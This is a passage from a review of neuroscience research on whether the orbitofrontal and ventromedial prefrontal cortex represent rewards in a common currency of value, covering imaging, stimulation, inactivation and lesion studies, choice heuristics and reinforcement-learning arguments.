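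Zhang, Fanning and colleagues (2017), in *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category*, scanned 18 people who saw shapes that predicted one of four outcomes: winning money, losing money, a picture of a pleasant face, or a shock to the ankle. Each outcome came in four strengths. The sums won, for example, were $1, $5, $20 and $100. The predicted outcome arrived on a third of trials, and on every trial the participants rated the shape's pleasantness from 1 to 9. The researchers took the rating as the value and computed

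salience = (rating − 5)²,

since 5 is the neutral point. Ratings of 1 and 9 are at opposite ends of the value scale, but both have a salience of 16.

Average activity in the vmPFC followed value (p = 0.022) and showed no significant effect of salience (p = 0.29). Activity in the ventral striatum followed both, while activity in parts of the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula, a fold of cortex beneath the temples, followed salience. The vmPFC result makes it unlikely that value signals there merely reflect attention or arousal. However, Zhang and colleagues had chosen the vmPFC region in advance based on earlier work, and their whole-brain search found value signals more reliably in the lateral OFC and the parietal cortex.

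Zhang and colleagues also found that the pattern of activity in the vmPFC, but not its average activity, contained information about which of the four categories the person was expecting. They regard their results as strong support for a common currency, and suggest that the brain may keep category information close to value so that it can combine them flexibly. But one would equally expect an area to contain both kinds of information if reward-specific values on a common scale met there. The value result concerns average activity, so, as in the overlap studies, separate neurons for money, faces and shocks could produce it.

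### The same money, seen and heard

Two experiments tested whether value signals depend on the sense through which an option is perceived. Both used only money as the reward, so a signal that responds to the value of sounds but not of pictures is specific to a sense, not necessarily to a type of reward.

Shuster and Levy (2018), in *Common Sense in Choice*, offered people a choice between 10 Israeli shekels for certain and a lottery. On some trials the amount and the chance of winning appeared on a screen, and on others a recorded voice read them out. The researchers estimated each lottery's subjective value as

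value = p × Xᵅ,

where p is the chance of winning, X is the amount, and α measures the person's attitude to risk. With an α of 0.5, a 30% chance of 50 shekels is worth 0.3 × √50, or about 2.1, and the certain 10 shekels are worth √10, or about 3.2. Such a person would take the 10 shekels, even though the lottery pays 15 on average.

Shuster and Levy scanned 26 people who saw written lotteries and heard spoken ones. Activity in the front part of the vmPFC followed the value of both kinds, and a decoder trained on activity from written lotteries could also decode the value of spoken ones, and vice versa. They found value signals specific to one sense only in sensory areas, where the auditory cortex responded to the value of spoken lotteries and a higher visual area responded to the value of written ones.

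Dang and colleagues later found such signals in the frontal lobe too. Their 20 participants chose between two tones, two coloured checkerboards, or a tone and a checkerboard. Rewards were available on about a third of trials, in proportions that changed from block to block, so participants had to track which option had been rewarded more often. Signals for the value of sounds and of pictures appeared in separate parts of the lateral and posterior OFC, while a signal for both appeared in the vmPFC. The separate OFC signals disappeared in a control task with the same sights and sounds, in which coloured feedback showed participants whether to keep or switch their choice. These signals therefore depended on valuing the options, not just seeing or hearing them.

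The need to learn may explain why the two teams got different results in the OFC. Shuster and Levy told participants the odds and amounts of each lottery, whereas Dang and colleagues' participants had to learn each tone's value from the rewards that had recently followed it. An experiment that varied both the sense used to present the options and the kind of reward would show whether the OFC represents value separately by sense, by kind of reward, or by both.

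### Signals for a particular reward

Researchers can use adaptation to test whether a single voxel contains separate neurons for different rewards. Neurons usually respond less to something they have just responded to. If a voxel contains separate neurons for chocolate and for crisps, a cue for chocolate should produce a smaller response after another chocolate cue than after a crisps cue, because the chocolate neurons have already adapted. If all the neurons respond to both foods alike, the response should be the same whichever food was cued before.

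In *Segregated encoding of reward-identity and stimulus-reward associations in human orbitofrontal cortex* (2013), Klein-Flügge, Barron and colleagues used this method with pictures that predicted different foods. They controlled for value, so that repeating a food did not also repeat its value, and linked each food to two pictures, so that they could repeat the food without repeating the picture. In a medial region towards the back of the OFC, the response adapted when the food was repeated, whichever picture had predicted it. Further forward and to the side, it adapted only when the same combination of picture and food was repeated.

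This is the best imaging evidence that some OFC neurons distinguish between rewards. It is still indirect, because a region's response can also shrink when the areas that send it input have adapted. It also concerns a reward's identity more than its value, because a neuron that responded specifically to chocolate, at the same rate whether the person was hungry or full, would adapt in the same way.

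*Neural Mechanisms Underlying Expectation-Guided Decision-Making* describes a 2015 experiment in which Howard and colleagues varied both the identity and the value of expected rewards. For each participant, they chose a sweet and a savoury food odour that the person found equally pleasant, then diluted both to make less pleasant versions. A different symbol predicted each of the four odours. Activity patterns in the lateral OFC, the anterior cingulate cortex and the hippocampus distinguished sweet from savoury. Patterns in the medial OFC tracked how pleasant the expected odour was, whether sweet or savoury. Two food odours are a narrow test of a common currency, but the experiment found signals for both identity and pleasantness in the same brains during the same task.

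Decoding in the OFC can succeed by very small margins. In *Converging prefrontal pathways support associative and perceptual features of conditioned stimuli*, a program used activity in the posterior OFC to identify which of four odours each of 15 people was smelling. It was right about 28% of the time before the people learned to associate the odours with rewards and about 29% afterwards, compared with 25% by chance. Enel and colleagues' program did far better with recordings from monkeys' neurons. Failing to find reward identity in part of the human OFC is therefore weak evidence that it is absent there.

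Until recently, no one had shown that these identity signals influence what people choose. In *Identity-specific reward expectations in orbitofrontal cortex guide goal-directed choices*, Witkowski, Henein and colleagues (2026) trained 30 hungry people to associate abstract symbols with two equally attractive food odours, such as orange and popcorn. In a separate game, the participants learned which planets to visit for each odour. On the test day, they saw two symbols before each choice of planet. When both symbols predicted the orange odour, participants tended to choose a planet where they had learned to find it.

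When one symbol predicted orange and the other popcorn, people chose each odour about half the time, and the activity pattern in the left lateral OFC before the choice tended to resemble the pattern for the odour they went on to choose (p = 0.009). This result depended somewhat on how Witkowski and colleagues drew the region's boundaries. When they set the boundaries for each participant using only the other participants' data, the effect was marginal (p = 0.054), although a version of the analysis that ruled out the appearance of the symbols as an explanation remained significant (p = 0.038).

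In their commentary *Wanting this, not that*, Charbonneau and Rich (2026) take the experiment as a challenge to the standard view that the brain reduces rewards to interchangeable amounts of value. That view predicts that people should choose two equally pleasant options equally often. A defender of a common currency could reply that the symbols may have briefly made popcorn more valuable than orange, much as Rolls thinks a first taste raises the value of a food, and that the brain could then have compared the new values in a common currency. Even then, something specific to popcorn had to change its value before the comparison. The experiment therefore shows that reward identity affects the decision, but it doesn't show that the values being compared are themselves reward-specific.

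### From the orbital surface to the medial wall

Across these experiments, the OFC tends to contain information about which reward is coming, while the vmPFC, especially on the inner surface of the hemisphere, tends to track value regardless of the reward. The review *Prefrontal cortex interactions with the amygdala in primates* describes the human results similarly. Studies from different laboratories, with different rewards and more than one method of analysis, support this broad division.

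The finer anatomy is much less certain. McNamee and colleagues found category-specific values in the medial OFC and shared values above it, whereas in the medial OFC Howard and colleagues found value regardless of identity, and Klein-Flügge and colleagues found reward identity. *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Expectation-Guided Decision-Making* makes the findings look tidier than they are by describing McNamee and colleagues' shared values as medial and, incorrectly, their category-specific values as lateral. Some of the disagreement may arise because researchers draw the border between the OFC and the vmPFC in different places. Small samples and the weak signal from the OFC could also contribute.

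The division between reward-specific value in the OFC and general value in the vmPFC is not absolute. Zhang and colleagues found category information in the vmPFC and a signal for value across categories in the lateral OFC.

The shared signal in the vmPFC does not seem to arise only from choosing. It appeared when Zhang and colleagues' participants merely rated what they expected, and when McNamee and colleagues' participants bid on one item at a time. This makes it harder to explain as the human equivalent of the monkeys' chosen value neurons. The signal also fits poorly with Rolls's view that the vmPFC compares rewards, because his theory requires reward-specific inputs there and the most consistent signal is general. But the general signal could exist alongside specific ones that fMRI detects less easily, and it could serve a purpose other than choice, such as judging how good a situation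 is. The blood signal peaks about five seconds after the activity that causes it, while McNamee and colleagues' participants took about two seconds to bid, so we cannot tell from this kind of imaging whether the brain combines rewards into a general value before it compares them.

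## Stimulation, inactivation and lesion experiments

To find out whether value signals influence choice, rather than merely accompany it, researchers have to change the neurons' activity and see whether choices change too. They can excite neurons with an electric current, silence an area for hours with a drug or for seconds with light, or study animals and people with permanent damage to it (a lesion).

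The ideal test of whether reward-specific values enter the comparison would be to stimulate only the neurons that encode the value of juice A and see whether the monkey chose A more often. An electrode can't do this in the OFC because the neurons for A and B lie side by side and the current excites both.

### Raising two values by different amounts

Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*, got around this problem by using range adaptation. An offer value neuron spreads its full span of firing over whatever range of values its juice takes. Suppose that in one session, measured in drops of B, offers of A are worth up to 4 and offers of B up to 10. If the current adds a tenth of the span to every neuron, the extra firing is equivalent to an extra 0.4 of value for A and an extra 1 for B. Both offers become more attractive,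 but B gains more, so the monkey should choose B more often. In general,

change in exchange rate = s × (range of A − range of B),

where s is the fraction of the span that the current adds. In the example, this is 0.1 × (4 − 10) = −0.6. A monkey that normally treats one drop of A as worth three drops of B should now treat it as worth 2.4.

Two monkeys chose between juices that appeared together on the left and right of a screen. On about half the trials, a 50-microampere current stimulated the central OFC for the full second that the offers were visible. As predicted, the exchange rate tended to shift in favour of the juice with the larger range. Across sessions, the shift correlated with the difference in ranges at 0.53 in one monkey and 0.29 in the other, so the difference accounted for about 28% and 8% of the variation in the shift. These effects are modest, but one would expect some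 noise because the current probably did not excite the neurons equally well in every session.

Ballesta and colleagues tested whether the monkeys were instead falling back on whichever juice they chose most often, since they tended to choose a juice more in sessions where it had the larger range. In the 31 sessions in which the monkeys had chosen the two juices about equally often, the correlation was if anything stronger. The researchers also ran 33 pairs of back-to-back sessions, with the electrode left in place and the same juices offered in different amounts. The bias usually changed in the predicted direction (p = 0.007).

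The bias is attributed to offer value neurons by elimination. Chosen juice neurons don't adapt to the range of values. Chosen value neurons adapt to the larger of the two ranges, whichever juice it belongs to, so exciting them should not favour either juice.

The bias also supports the correction that Rustichini and colleagues had proposed, in which a later stage of the circuit weights each group's firing by the range of its juice. If the brain compared uncorrected firing rates, the current would add the same amount to both sides, and the additions would cancel out. With the correction, the addition for the juice with the larger range gets more weight, which biases choices towards that juice.

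This experiment comes closest to separating common currency from reward-specific value. If one population of general value neurons had represented both offers, the current should have raised both values by the same amount. Neurons tied to the left and right of the screen could not easily explain the bias either, because each juice appeared on both sides, so both sides had the same range of values. The values that influenced the choice therefore seem to have been specific to each juice. But the neurons may have been tied to those juices only during that session, since OFC neurons can switch to new juices when the offers change. And because every reward was a drink, the experiment can't show how the brain compares food with warmth.

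### Disturbing the comparison

In another experiment from the same paper, the two offers appeared one after the other in the centre of the screen. A current of at least 100 microamperes during either offer biased choices towards the other one (p < 0.001 for both offers). Ballesta and colleagues think that such a strong current interferes with the valuation of whichever offer is on the screen. It may do so by sending impulses backwards along nerve fibres, where they collide with natural ones.

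The disruption caused by the current shows that the OFC helps to value offers, but not that its signals are reward-specific. The current would have caused the same disruption if a single group of neurons encoded the value of whatever was on the screen.

The strong current also made choices less consistent, but only when it came during the second offer. The monkey can't compare the offers until it has seen both, so the current might have disturbed the comparison. However, a current this strong can also affect nearby fibres that connect other brain areas.

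In 2022, Ballesta and colleagues repeated the experiment with only 5 to 15 microamperes. They stimulated during the first offer in 49 sessions and during the second in 42. The exchange rate between the juices did not change in either case, but choices again became more variable with stimulation during the second offer.

To see the difference between these two measures, suppose one drop of A is worth three drops of B. The monkey might normally choose B on 10% of trials when offered two drops of it, 50% when offered three and 90% when offered four. If the current made B more valuable, all three percentages would rise. If it only made the comparison noisier, the percentages might become 25%, 50% and 75%, and the monkey would still be indifferent at three drops.

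The increase in variability was larger than that caused by 125 microamperes, whereas currents of 25 and 50 microamperes had caused no significant increase. Ballesta and colleagues speculate that the weakest currents mainly excite inhibitory neurons, which are small and easy to trigger, and so upset the balance between excitation and inhibition. The monkeys didn't make more errors, such as looking away too early, and they responded as quickly as before, so a loss of motivation is unlikely.

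The result favours Padoa-Schioppa's view that the OFC takes part in the comparison over Rolls's view that area 10 makes the comparison. But other areas may contribute, and a monkey looking at the second offer must also remember the value of the first, so the current could have disturbed that memory. The experiment does not distinguish common currency from reward-specific value. Rolls's attractor network, which also depends on a balance between excitation and inhibition, would work with either kind of input.

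Silencing the OFC has a similar effect. Setogawa and colleagues injected muscimol, a drug that inhibits neurons, into area 13 on both sides of the brain in two monkeys. The monkeys picked the less valuable offer more often than after saline injections, but only when the two values were close. They also took longer to choose. The offers differed in the number of drops of liquid and the work needed to earn them, but not in the kind of reward, so this experiment shows only that the region matters for choice.

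### Choosing after one food has lost its value

Outcome devaluation tests whether an animal changes its choices immediately after eating its fill of one food. Suppose one picture brings a monkey a peanut and another brings an M&M, but the monkey's brain has stored only that each picture is worth 5. After a meal of peanuts, the peanut picture should be worth less, but the monkey hasn't chosen it since the meal and so can't have learned its new value from experience. The stored values don't include which food each picture brings, so the brain has no basis for lowering only the peanut picture's value. A monkey that avoids the peanut picture straight away must therefore have used information about which food it brings.

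So a value that doesn't identify the reward isn't enough to pass the test. But once the brain has used the food's identity to work out that the pictures are now worth 2 and 5, it could compare those numbers as plain amounts. The test shows that reward identity affects values before the comparison, but it doesn't show that the values are still reward-specific when they are compared.

Murray, Moylan and colleagues (2015), in *Specialized areas for value updating and goal selection*, used the test to find out when different parts of the OFC are needed. Five monkeys learned 60 pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair brought food, which was one kind for half the pairs and another kind for the rest. The monkeys then chose between pictures for the two foods, with and without a meal of one of them beforehand. If the foods are peanuts and M&Ms, the score is

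shift = [(P − P′) + (M − M′)] ÷ (P + M),

where P is the number of peanut pictures the monkey normally chooses and P′ is the number it chooses after a meal of peanuts. M and M′ are the same for M&Ms. If a monkey's choices of peanut pictures fell from 18 to 6 and its choices of M&M pictures fell from 12 to 3, the shift would be 21 ÷ 30, or 0.7. If the meals made no difference, it would be 0.

The researchers injected a drug that silences neurons either into area 13, towards the back of the OFC, or into area 11, about 5 mm further forward. They compared the scores with those after injections of saline:

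| Area silenced | Injection before the meal | Injection after the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Area 13 | Smaller shift (d = 2.51) | No significant effect |
| Area 11 | No significant effect | Smaller shift (d = 1.95) |

Here d is the average fall in the score divided by the standard deviation of that fall across the monkeys. A high d means that the fall was consistent across monkeys, but not necessarily large. Murray and colleagues describe the effect of silencing area 11 as relatively mild.

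Inactivation experiments suggest that area 13 updates a food's value while a monkey eats a meal of it, and that area 11 later uses the new value to choose between pictures that predict foods. Earlier work had found that the amygdala, like area 13, is needed during the meal but not afterwards. This division of roles may help to explain how a picture loses value even though the monkey doesn't see it during the meal, which is hard to reconcile with Rolls's model of weakening synapses. If area 13 and the amygdala update the value of peanuts, area 11 can apply the new value to any picture that predicts peanuts.

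The monkeys chose normally when the researchers silenced area 11 before the meal. This is hard to explain because the drug probably lasts for hours, so area 11 should still have been silent during the choices. Murray and colleagues suggest that other areas take over when area 11 is silent during the update, but they did not test this.

After either injection, the monkeys still avoided the food they had just eaten when they could see the two foods themselves. These areas therefore don't seem necessary for feeling sated, or for every choice between foods. They seem to matter when the monkey has to work out from a picture what a food is now worth. But it is easy to choose between a food the monkey is tired of and one it isn't. Setogawa and colleagues found errors only when values were close, so silencing either area might still impair harder choices between visible foods.

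An earlier experiment by West and colleagues gave a different result. As *The drive to strive* explains, silencing the OFC impaired the monkeys' choices whether the injection came before or after the meal. The OFC was silent during the choices in both cases, so it might be needed both to update values and to choose, or only to choose. Murray and colleagues think West's injections, made in a central part of the OFC, reached both areas 11 and 13.

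Lesion experiments by Rudebeck and Murray, cited in the 2015 paper, show that the test requires areas 11 and 13 together, but not area 14, which is nearer the midline. Many anatomists include area 14 in the vmPFC, so a region that may carry general value seems unnecessary for a test that depends on knowing which reward is coming. This fits the idea that general and reward-specific value signals are at least partly separate, but it does not show which kind the brain compares in an ordinary choice.

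People show a similar pattern. *Prefrontal cortex interactions with the amygdala in primates* describes an experiment that applied magnetic pulses to the lateral prefrontal cortex to disrupt the OFC's connections indirectly. Afterwards, participants kept choosing pictures that predicted a devalued food odour. The pulses did not affect how they rated the odours, so they knew what they liked but failed to use that knowledge when choosing between pictures.

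### Inconsistent choices after brain damage

Camille and colleagues (2011), in *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts value maximization in humans*, tested whether people with damage to the vmPFC and the neighbouring OFC choose consistently. Participants chose between bundles with different amounts of two foods. People with this damage were more likely to make sets of choices that no single ranking of the bundles could explain.

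Inconsistent choices are what one would expect if the damage had made values unstable. The finding shows that this part of the frontal lobe contributes to consistent choice, but not that the lost values were in a common currency, since reward-specific values can also keep choices consistent. Lesions also rarely follow the borders of a single area, and they can cut fibres that connect other regions.

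### Conflicting results in rats and mice

Researchers can use optogenetics to silence a brain area just while an animal is choosing. They make neurons produce a light-sensitive protein, either with a virus or by breeding transgenic animals, then shine light into the area through a thin fibre. Experiments with this method have given conflicting results about whether rodents need the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) to make economic choices.

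Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, trained six rats to choose between pellets of different flavours. Symbols on two touchscreens showed the flavour and number of pellets on offer. The rats' average exchange rate between flavours was about 1.65 whether or not light was silencing the medial OFC, and the experimenters could have detected a change of about a tenth. Silencing did not make the rats' choices more variable, and their choices across sets of three flavours remained broadly transitive. The patients, by contrast, chose inconsistently, but human brain damage is permanent and usually covers a larger region.

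The light silenced neurons in brain slices taken from some of the rats. It made other rats give up sooner when each pellet required more lever presses than the last. The method therefore worked, but the medial OFC was not necessary for these choices.

The same laboratory had previously found that silencing the lateral OFC did not affect the rats' choices between pellets, but stopped them from changing their responses to a cue after the food it predicted had lost value. If both results are right, a rat can make a well-practised choice without the OFC signals it needs to adjust to devaluation. It might use a value stored for each symbol, without any information about flavour. But the devaluation test was a separate task, so these results don't show that the rats chose this way. Gardner and colleagues suggest that several circuits can each support a familiar choice, and that the OFC may matter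 more when the options are new or changing.

In mice, Kuwabara and colleagues found the opposite. Their animals chose between water and sugar water. An odour identified each drink, and the odour's concentration indicated the amount. Silencing the lateral part of the OFC with light made choices more variable in all seven mice. It also raised the exchange rate between the drinks in some sessions and lowered it in others. Most of the mice relied more on simple habits, such as favouring one side or repeating their previous choice. The same light had none of these effects in three control mice without the light-sensitive protein.

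Kuwabara and colleagues suggest that the rat experiment did not silence the lateral OFC well enough. Viruses tend to work more reliably in mice than in rats. The mouse experiment also silenced the area by exciting its inhibitory neurons, which is often more effective than the method used in the rats. The rats did the choice test first, so the light-sensitive protein had longer to build up before the devaluation test, which did show an effect.

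The 2018 experiment answers part of this criticism. Choice testing began seven or eight weeks after the virus injections and continued for about eight weeks, with no sign of an effect at any stage. But the experiment silenced the medial OFC, so it can't rule out a problem with the earlier experiment on the lateral OFC.

A difference between species can't be the whole explanation, because *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (Gore, Hernandez and colleagues, 2023) reports that silencing the ventrolateral OFC disrupted choices in 12 rats. The rats chose between blackcurrant- and lemon-flavoured water. With the OFC silenced, they chose the larger reward less reliably and took longer over easy choices. Their preferences between flavours also changed, and a rat's preference with the OFC silenced did not correlate significantly with its usual one. They had not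 simply forgotten what the cues were worth, because they still responded faster to cues for larger rewards when they saw only one cue and had no choice to make.

Gore and colleagues think training may explain the conflict. Their rats learned about each cue on its own and saw pairs of cues only in test sessions, so they had little opportunity to form a habit for each pair. Gardner's rats had practised choosing between pairs for weeks. This explanation fits Gardner and colleagues' suggestion that the OFC matters less for familiar choices. But Kuwabara's mice had also practised the full choice task for at least five days. The experiments also differed in which part of the OFC they silenced and how well they silenced it. None of these experiments varied only the amount of training.

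Gore and colleagues also silenced the dorsomedial striatum, which receives fibres from the OFC, and, in other rats, the fibres themselves. Both manipulations made the rats less likely to choose the larger reward but left their flavour preferences intact. The researchers suggest that information about flavour may leave the OFC by another route. That would be evidence against the idea that the brain combines flavour and amount into a single value before choosing. But noise in a single combined value would have the same effect, because the rat would choose less reliably but remain indifferent at the same exchange rate.

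Gore and colleagues also found that neurons in the rat OFC, like those in mice, mainly represented the value of the option on the left or right. Silencing these neurons can show whether the area is needed for a choice, but not whether the primate OFC compares reward-specific values.

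## Choice behaviour and the objection that the brain computes no values

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that the brain often chooses between rewards without first giving them values. Both sides in the dispute over common currency assume that the values come first. Hayden and Niv define value as a scalar (a single number) that is cardinal and abstract. A cardinal value measures how much an option is worth by itself, not just whether it is better than another option. An abstract value can apply to any good, such as food, water or free time, so it is a common currency in the strict sense.

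Hayden and Niv accept that the brain can compute such values when it has to, but they think most choices don't need them. A very thirsty person offered an orange or a car may take the orange, and someone who has to get somewhere will take the car, without assigning a value to either.

Rolls's theory could still be correct if the brain does not represent abstract value, but it requires the exact value of each reward to enter the decision. If the brain chooses without representing how much things are worth, both his theory and his opponents' are wrong.

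### Firing that resembles a value signal

An OFC neuron that fires more for six drops of juice than for three may not be encoding value. The monkey probably pays more attention to the larger offer and may prepare a more vigorous movement to get it. Hayden and Niv think this problem is very hard to remove. Experimenters infer value from choices, so anything that affects choices will correlate with value.

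A signal can guide a good choice without measuring an option's full worth. When a honeybee swarm needs a new home, scouts inspect sites that differ in about 20 ways that matter, such as size and exposure to wind. Each scout checks only three or four of these, inaccurately, and then signals to the other bees how good the site seems. The sites compete for supporters until one wins. The scouts' signals correlate weakly with the quality of the sites, although no bee has calculated that quality.

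Hayden and Niv also cite an experiment by Tremblay and Schultz in which OFC neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse. This firing shows which reward the monkey prefers, but not how much either is worth, and it may reflect a comparison already made. The objection is weaker against the experiment with three juices, where neurons were menu invariant.

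In the stimulation experiment by Ballesta and colleagues, which Hayden and Niv do not discuss, the choice bias depended on the juice and not on the side of the screen. A planned eye movement is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the neurons could still have been encoding attention to a particular juice.

Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test, in which two pictures each promise 0.1 ml of juice and a third promises 0.2 ml. If neurons encode value, they should respond to the first two pictures, shown together for the first time, as they do to the third. Hayden and Niv knew of no experiment that had tried this. A neuron that tracked the volume of juice would also pass, so a better version would combine different juices. The bundle experiments came close to this, since some OFC neurons responded equally to different mixtures that the monkey liked equally, but those monkeys had practised extensively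 with such bundles.

A neuron that follows value imperfectly may also contribute to a code that many neurons share. *Reliable population code for subjective economic value from heterogeneous neuronal signals* tested monkeys on the continuity axiom. This axiom requires that if a monkey prefers A to B and B to C, it is indifferent between B and some gamble between A and C. The odds in that gamble measure where B's value lies between those of A and C, which a ranking alone cannot show. Individual OFC neurons differed in what they encoded, but the population represented subjective value reliably.

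*Abstract Value Encoding in Neural Populations But Not Single Neurons* (2023) compared responses to risky and safe options in five areas of the macaque brain. The codes for the two kinds of option did not detectably overlap, even when the monkeys valued the options equally. The paper found abstract value only in populations of neurons. Its single-neuron result fits Rolls's idea that values stay tied to their source, although the options differed in risk rather than in type of reward.

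### A cycle of preferences

People's choices provide a separate reason to doubt that they rely on values. Walasek and Brown give an example with three apartments, ranked here from best (1) to worst (3) on each attribute:

| | Apartment X | Apartment Y | Apartment Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rent | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Size | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Suppose that someone always picks the apartment that is better on more attributes. This person prefers X to Y because of its location and size, Y to Z because of its location and rent, and Z to X because of its rent and size. If fixed values produced these choices, it would have to be true that

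V(X) > V(Y), V(Y) > V(Z) and V(Z) > V(X).

The first two inequalities imply that V(X) is greater than V(Z), which contradicts the third, so no three numbers can satisfy them all. One could let the value of X depend on which apartment it is compared with, but that number would no longer be what X is worth by itself. Noise does not explain the cycle either, because the rule produces the same choices every time.

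Real cycles of preference are harder to interpret. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* describes a monkey that, when sated, preferred one food to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. But it chose only twice between each pair. With three foods, a monkey choosing at random would make the same choice both times for every pair and form a cycle about 3% of the time. Ten foods would form 120 sets of three, so a few such cycles would be unsurprising. Hunger also made the monkeys' choices more consistent, which suggests that some of the cycles came from indifference.

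Counting attributes is one of many heuristics that let people choose without calculating an option's overall value. Another is the priority heuristic, in which people compare options on the most important attribute first and move on to the next only if the difference is too small to matter. A monkey using this rule to choose between juices might take juice B if it offered at least three drops more than juice A, and otherwise take A, the flavour it prefers. Faced with one drop of A, it would switch to B at four drops, much like a monkey that values one drop of A as much as three of B. But with two drops of A, it would switch at five drops of B, whereas a monkey with a steady exchange rate of 3 would still prefer A until B reached six. Experiments that vary the amounts of both juices can distinguish this heuristic from a steady exchange rate, though a more elaborate heuristic could produce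 the same choices as one.

### Goals without a shared scale

Walasek and Brown think that people use such rules because some of the things they care about have no common measure. On their account, people can compare options only in terms of a "covering value", a standard set by something like a current goal. Suppose a university department is choosing between two job candidates. The first has an h-index (a measure of research influence) of 62 and a teaching score of 4 out of 10. The second has an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. The department should hire the first if it wants a researcher and the second if it wants a teacher. Walasek and Brown hold that if it wants both, no higher scale determines whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching. The department can decide by one standard alone, or count the standards on which each candidate wins.

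The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining several voters' rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. One of these is that the order of two options should not depend on a third. Walasek and Brown apply the theorem to a single chooser, with covering values in place of voters. If the covering values can't be traded off, and no single one always determines the choice, the chooser will be prone to cyclical preferences or to reversing a preference when another option becomes available. This is true even if the chooser knows more than how the options rank on each covering value.

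Walasek and Brown cite experiments in which people compared apartments by rent and distance from the city centre. When participants were allowed to say that they could not compare two apartments, they did so almost 20% of the time. In reply to the brain imaging evidence, Walasek and Brown suggest that activity that rises with the value of many rewards might represent how well an option meets the current goal, which would not require a single scale for all goals.

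Critics who argue that the brain computes no values use hunger and thirst as an example. Someone may prefer sorbet when thirsty and fries when hungry, and this change doesn't require a common scale for the two needs. Rolls would agree that the rewards are separate. But the values of food and water compete directly in his attractor network, so if hunger and thirst share no scale, both his theory and the common-currency theory fail.

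The animal evidence counts against such a strict separation. Walasek and Brown suggest that evolution could have given us a liking for symmetrical faces and for high-calorie drinks without the ability to trade one off against the other, but Watson and Platt's macaques traded juice for pictures of other monkeys. If a monkey followed one goal on each trial and ignored the other, the amount of juice it had to give up for a picture would not affect its choice. In Shizgal and Conover's rats, the values of sugar and brain stimulation even added together. People may still be unable to weigh research against teaching, but the rewards Rolls and his opponents disagree about are more like juice and pictures.

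### Learning what to do from a single number

An agent can also choose well because it has learned which actions to take, without learning what each is worth. Reinforcement learning is the study of how agents learn from reward. In policy-gradient methods, the agent stores a weight for each action, and a higher weight makes that action more probable. After each action it adjusts every weight by

change in weight = α × (R − b) × (c − p),

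where R is the reward the agent received, b is the reward it expected, and α sets the speed of learning. For each action, p is the probability of choosing it, and c is 1 if the agent chose it and 0 if it did not. In an actor-critic agent, a part called the critic predicts future reward and so supplies b, while the actor stores the weights.

Suppose one action brings juice, with a reward of 6, and another brings warmth, with a reward of 3. The agent starts by choosing each half the time, so it expects 4.5 on average. With α at 0.1, choosing juice raises the weight for juice by 0.1 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.075 and lowers the weight for warmth by the same amount. Choosing warmth brings less than expected, and the weights change in the same way. The agent eventually chooses juice almost every time.

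The agent would have reached the same policy if warmth had been worth 5, so no one can recover the values 6 and 3 from its final behaviour. Hayden and Niv give the example of four actions that bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The final weights might be 0, 0, 1 and 0, which give one of the two best actions the same weight as the worst.

Sripada replies that the agent used a common currency to learn. The rewards for juice and warmth had to be on one scale for the weights to move in the right direction. If the reward for warmth had been 12, the agent would have learned to choose warmth. Each reward also reached the learning rule as a number that did not indicate whether it came from juice or warmth. *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) agrees that policy-gradient methods need value for learning but not for acting. It traces this need to the goal that the standard theory sets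 for the agent, not to any particular algorithm.

This point about the algorithm is convincing, but animals may not learn quite this way. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right depending on the pitch of a sound. Dopamine release in the tail of the striatum accompanied the mice's movements and shrank as their responses to the sounds became predictable. It did not change when a reward was larger or smaller than expected. Stimulating this dopamine release made mice more likely to repeat whatever they had done in response to a sound. Some learning therefore happens without value. But modelling and further experiments showed that this signal can teach a mouse to pursue reward only alongside a second signal that does depend on reward.

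Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, studied nine thirsty mice learning to collect sweetened water. A model that learned a policy directly described the mice's learning better than one that learned values. In their fuller model, learning depended on how quickly the mouse reached the water, and dopamine determined the size of each adjustment, not its direction. Water was the only reward, so the experiment can't show whether mice learn about different rewards from a single number.

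Other results suggest that brains do store the values of actions. Critics had questioned the statistics behind earlier reports of neurons that encode these values, but *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* found that the signals were still present under a more rigorous analysis.

Outcome devaluation is harder to explain if animals choose only by learned policies. Straight after a meal of peanuts, a monkey avoids the picture paired with peanuts. Fixed weights can't explain this unless the monkey had already learned separate weights for when it was full of peanuts. Something in the monkey must lower the value of peanuts specifically, as Rolls's theory requires.

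### A broader kind of currency

Sripada also argues that a common currency can operate between decision systems when none exists between options. Suppose one brain system plans ahead and values option A at 12 and option B at 4, while another has learned a policy of choosing B. The brain can't compare those values with a policy, but it could estimate how good it is to rely on each system, given its past accuracy, speed and mental effort, and follow the better one.

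He treats heuristics the same way. He concedes that someone using a heuristic does not choose directly by the value of the options. But he argues that people learn which heuristic to use from how well each has worked and how much effort it took.

His third reply is that a value mechanism need not obey the axioms of utility theory. Suppose an employer chooses candidate A, who has the better personality, half the time and candidate B, who has the better work ethic, the other half. If a third candidate, S, who closely resembles A, then applies, the shares might become 25% for A, 25% for S and 50% for B. S has changed how often the employer chooses A relative to B, which psychologists call the similarity effect. Decision field theory explains the effect with a model in which the chooser's attention shifts between attributes, and each candidate's total grows by whatever advantage that candidate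 has on the attribute in focus. B alone gains when attention is on work ethic, while A and S share the gains when it is on personality.

*Risky choice* tested three monkeys on the independence axiom, under which mixing the same extra outcome into two gambles should not change the preference between them. The monkeys seldom reversed their preferences, but the strength of those preferences changed substantially. A model that multiplies value by a distorted estimate of probability fitted their choices better than standard expected utility did. Violating an axiom therefore does not prove that an animal lacks values.

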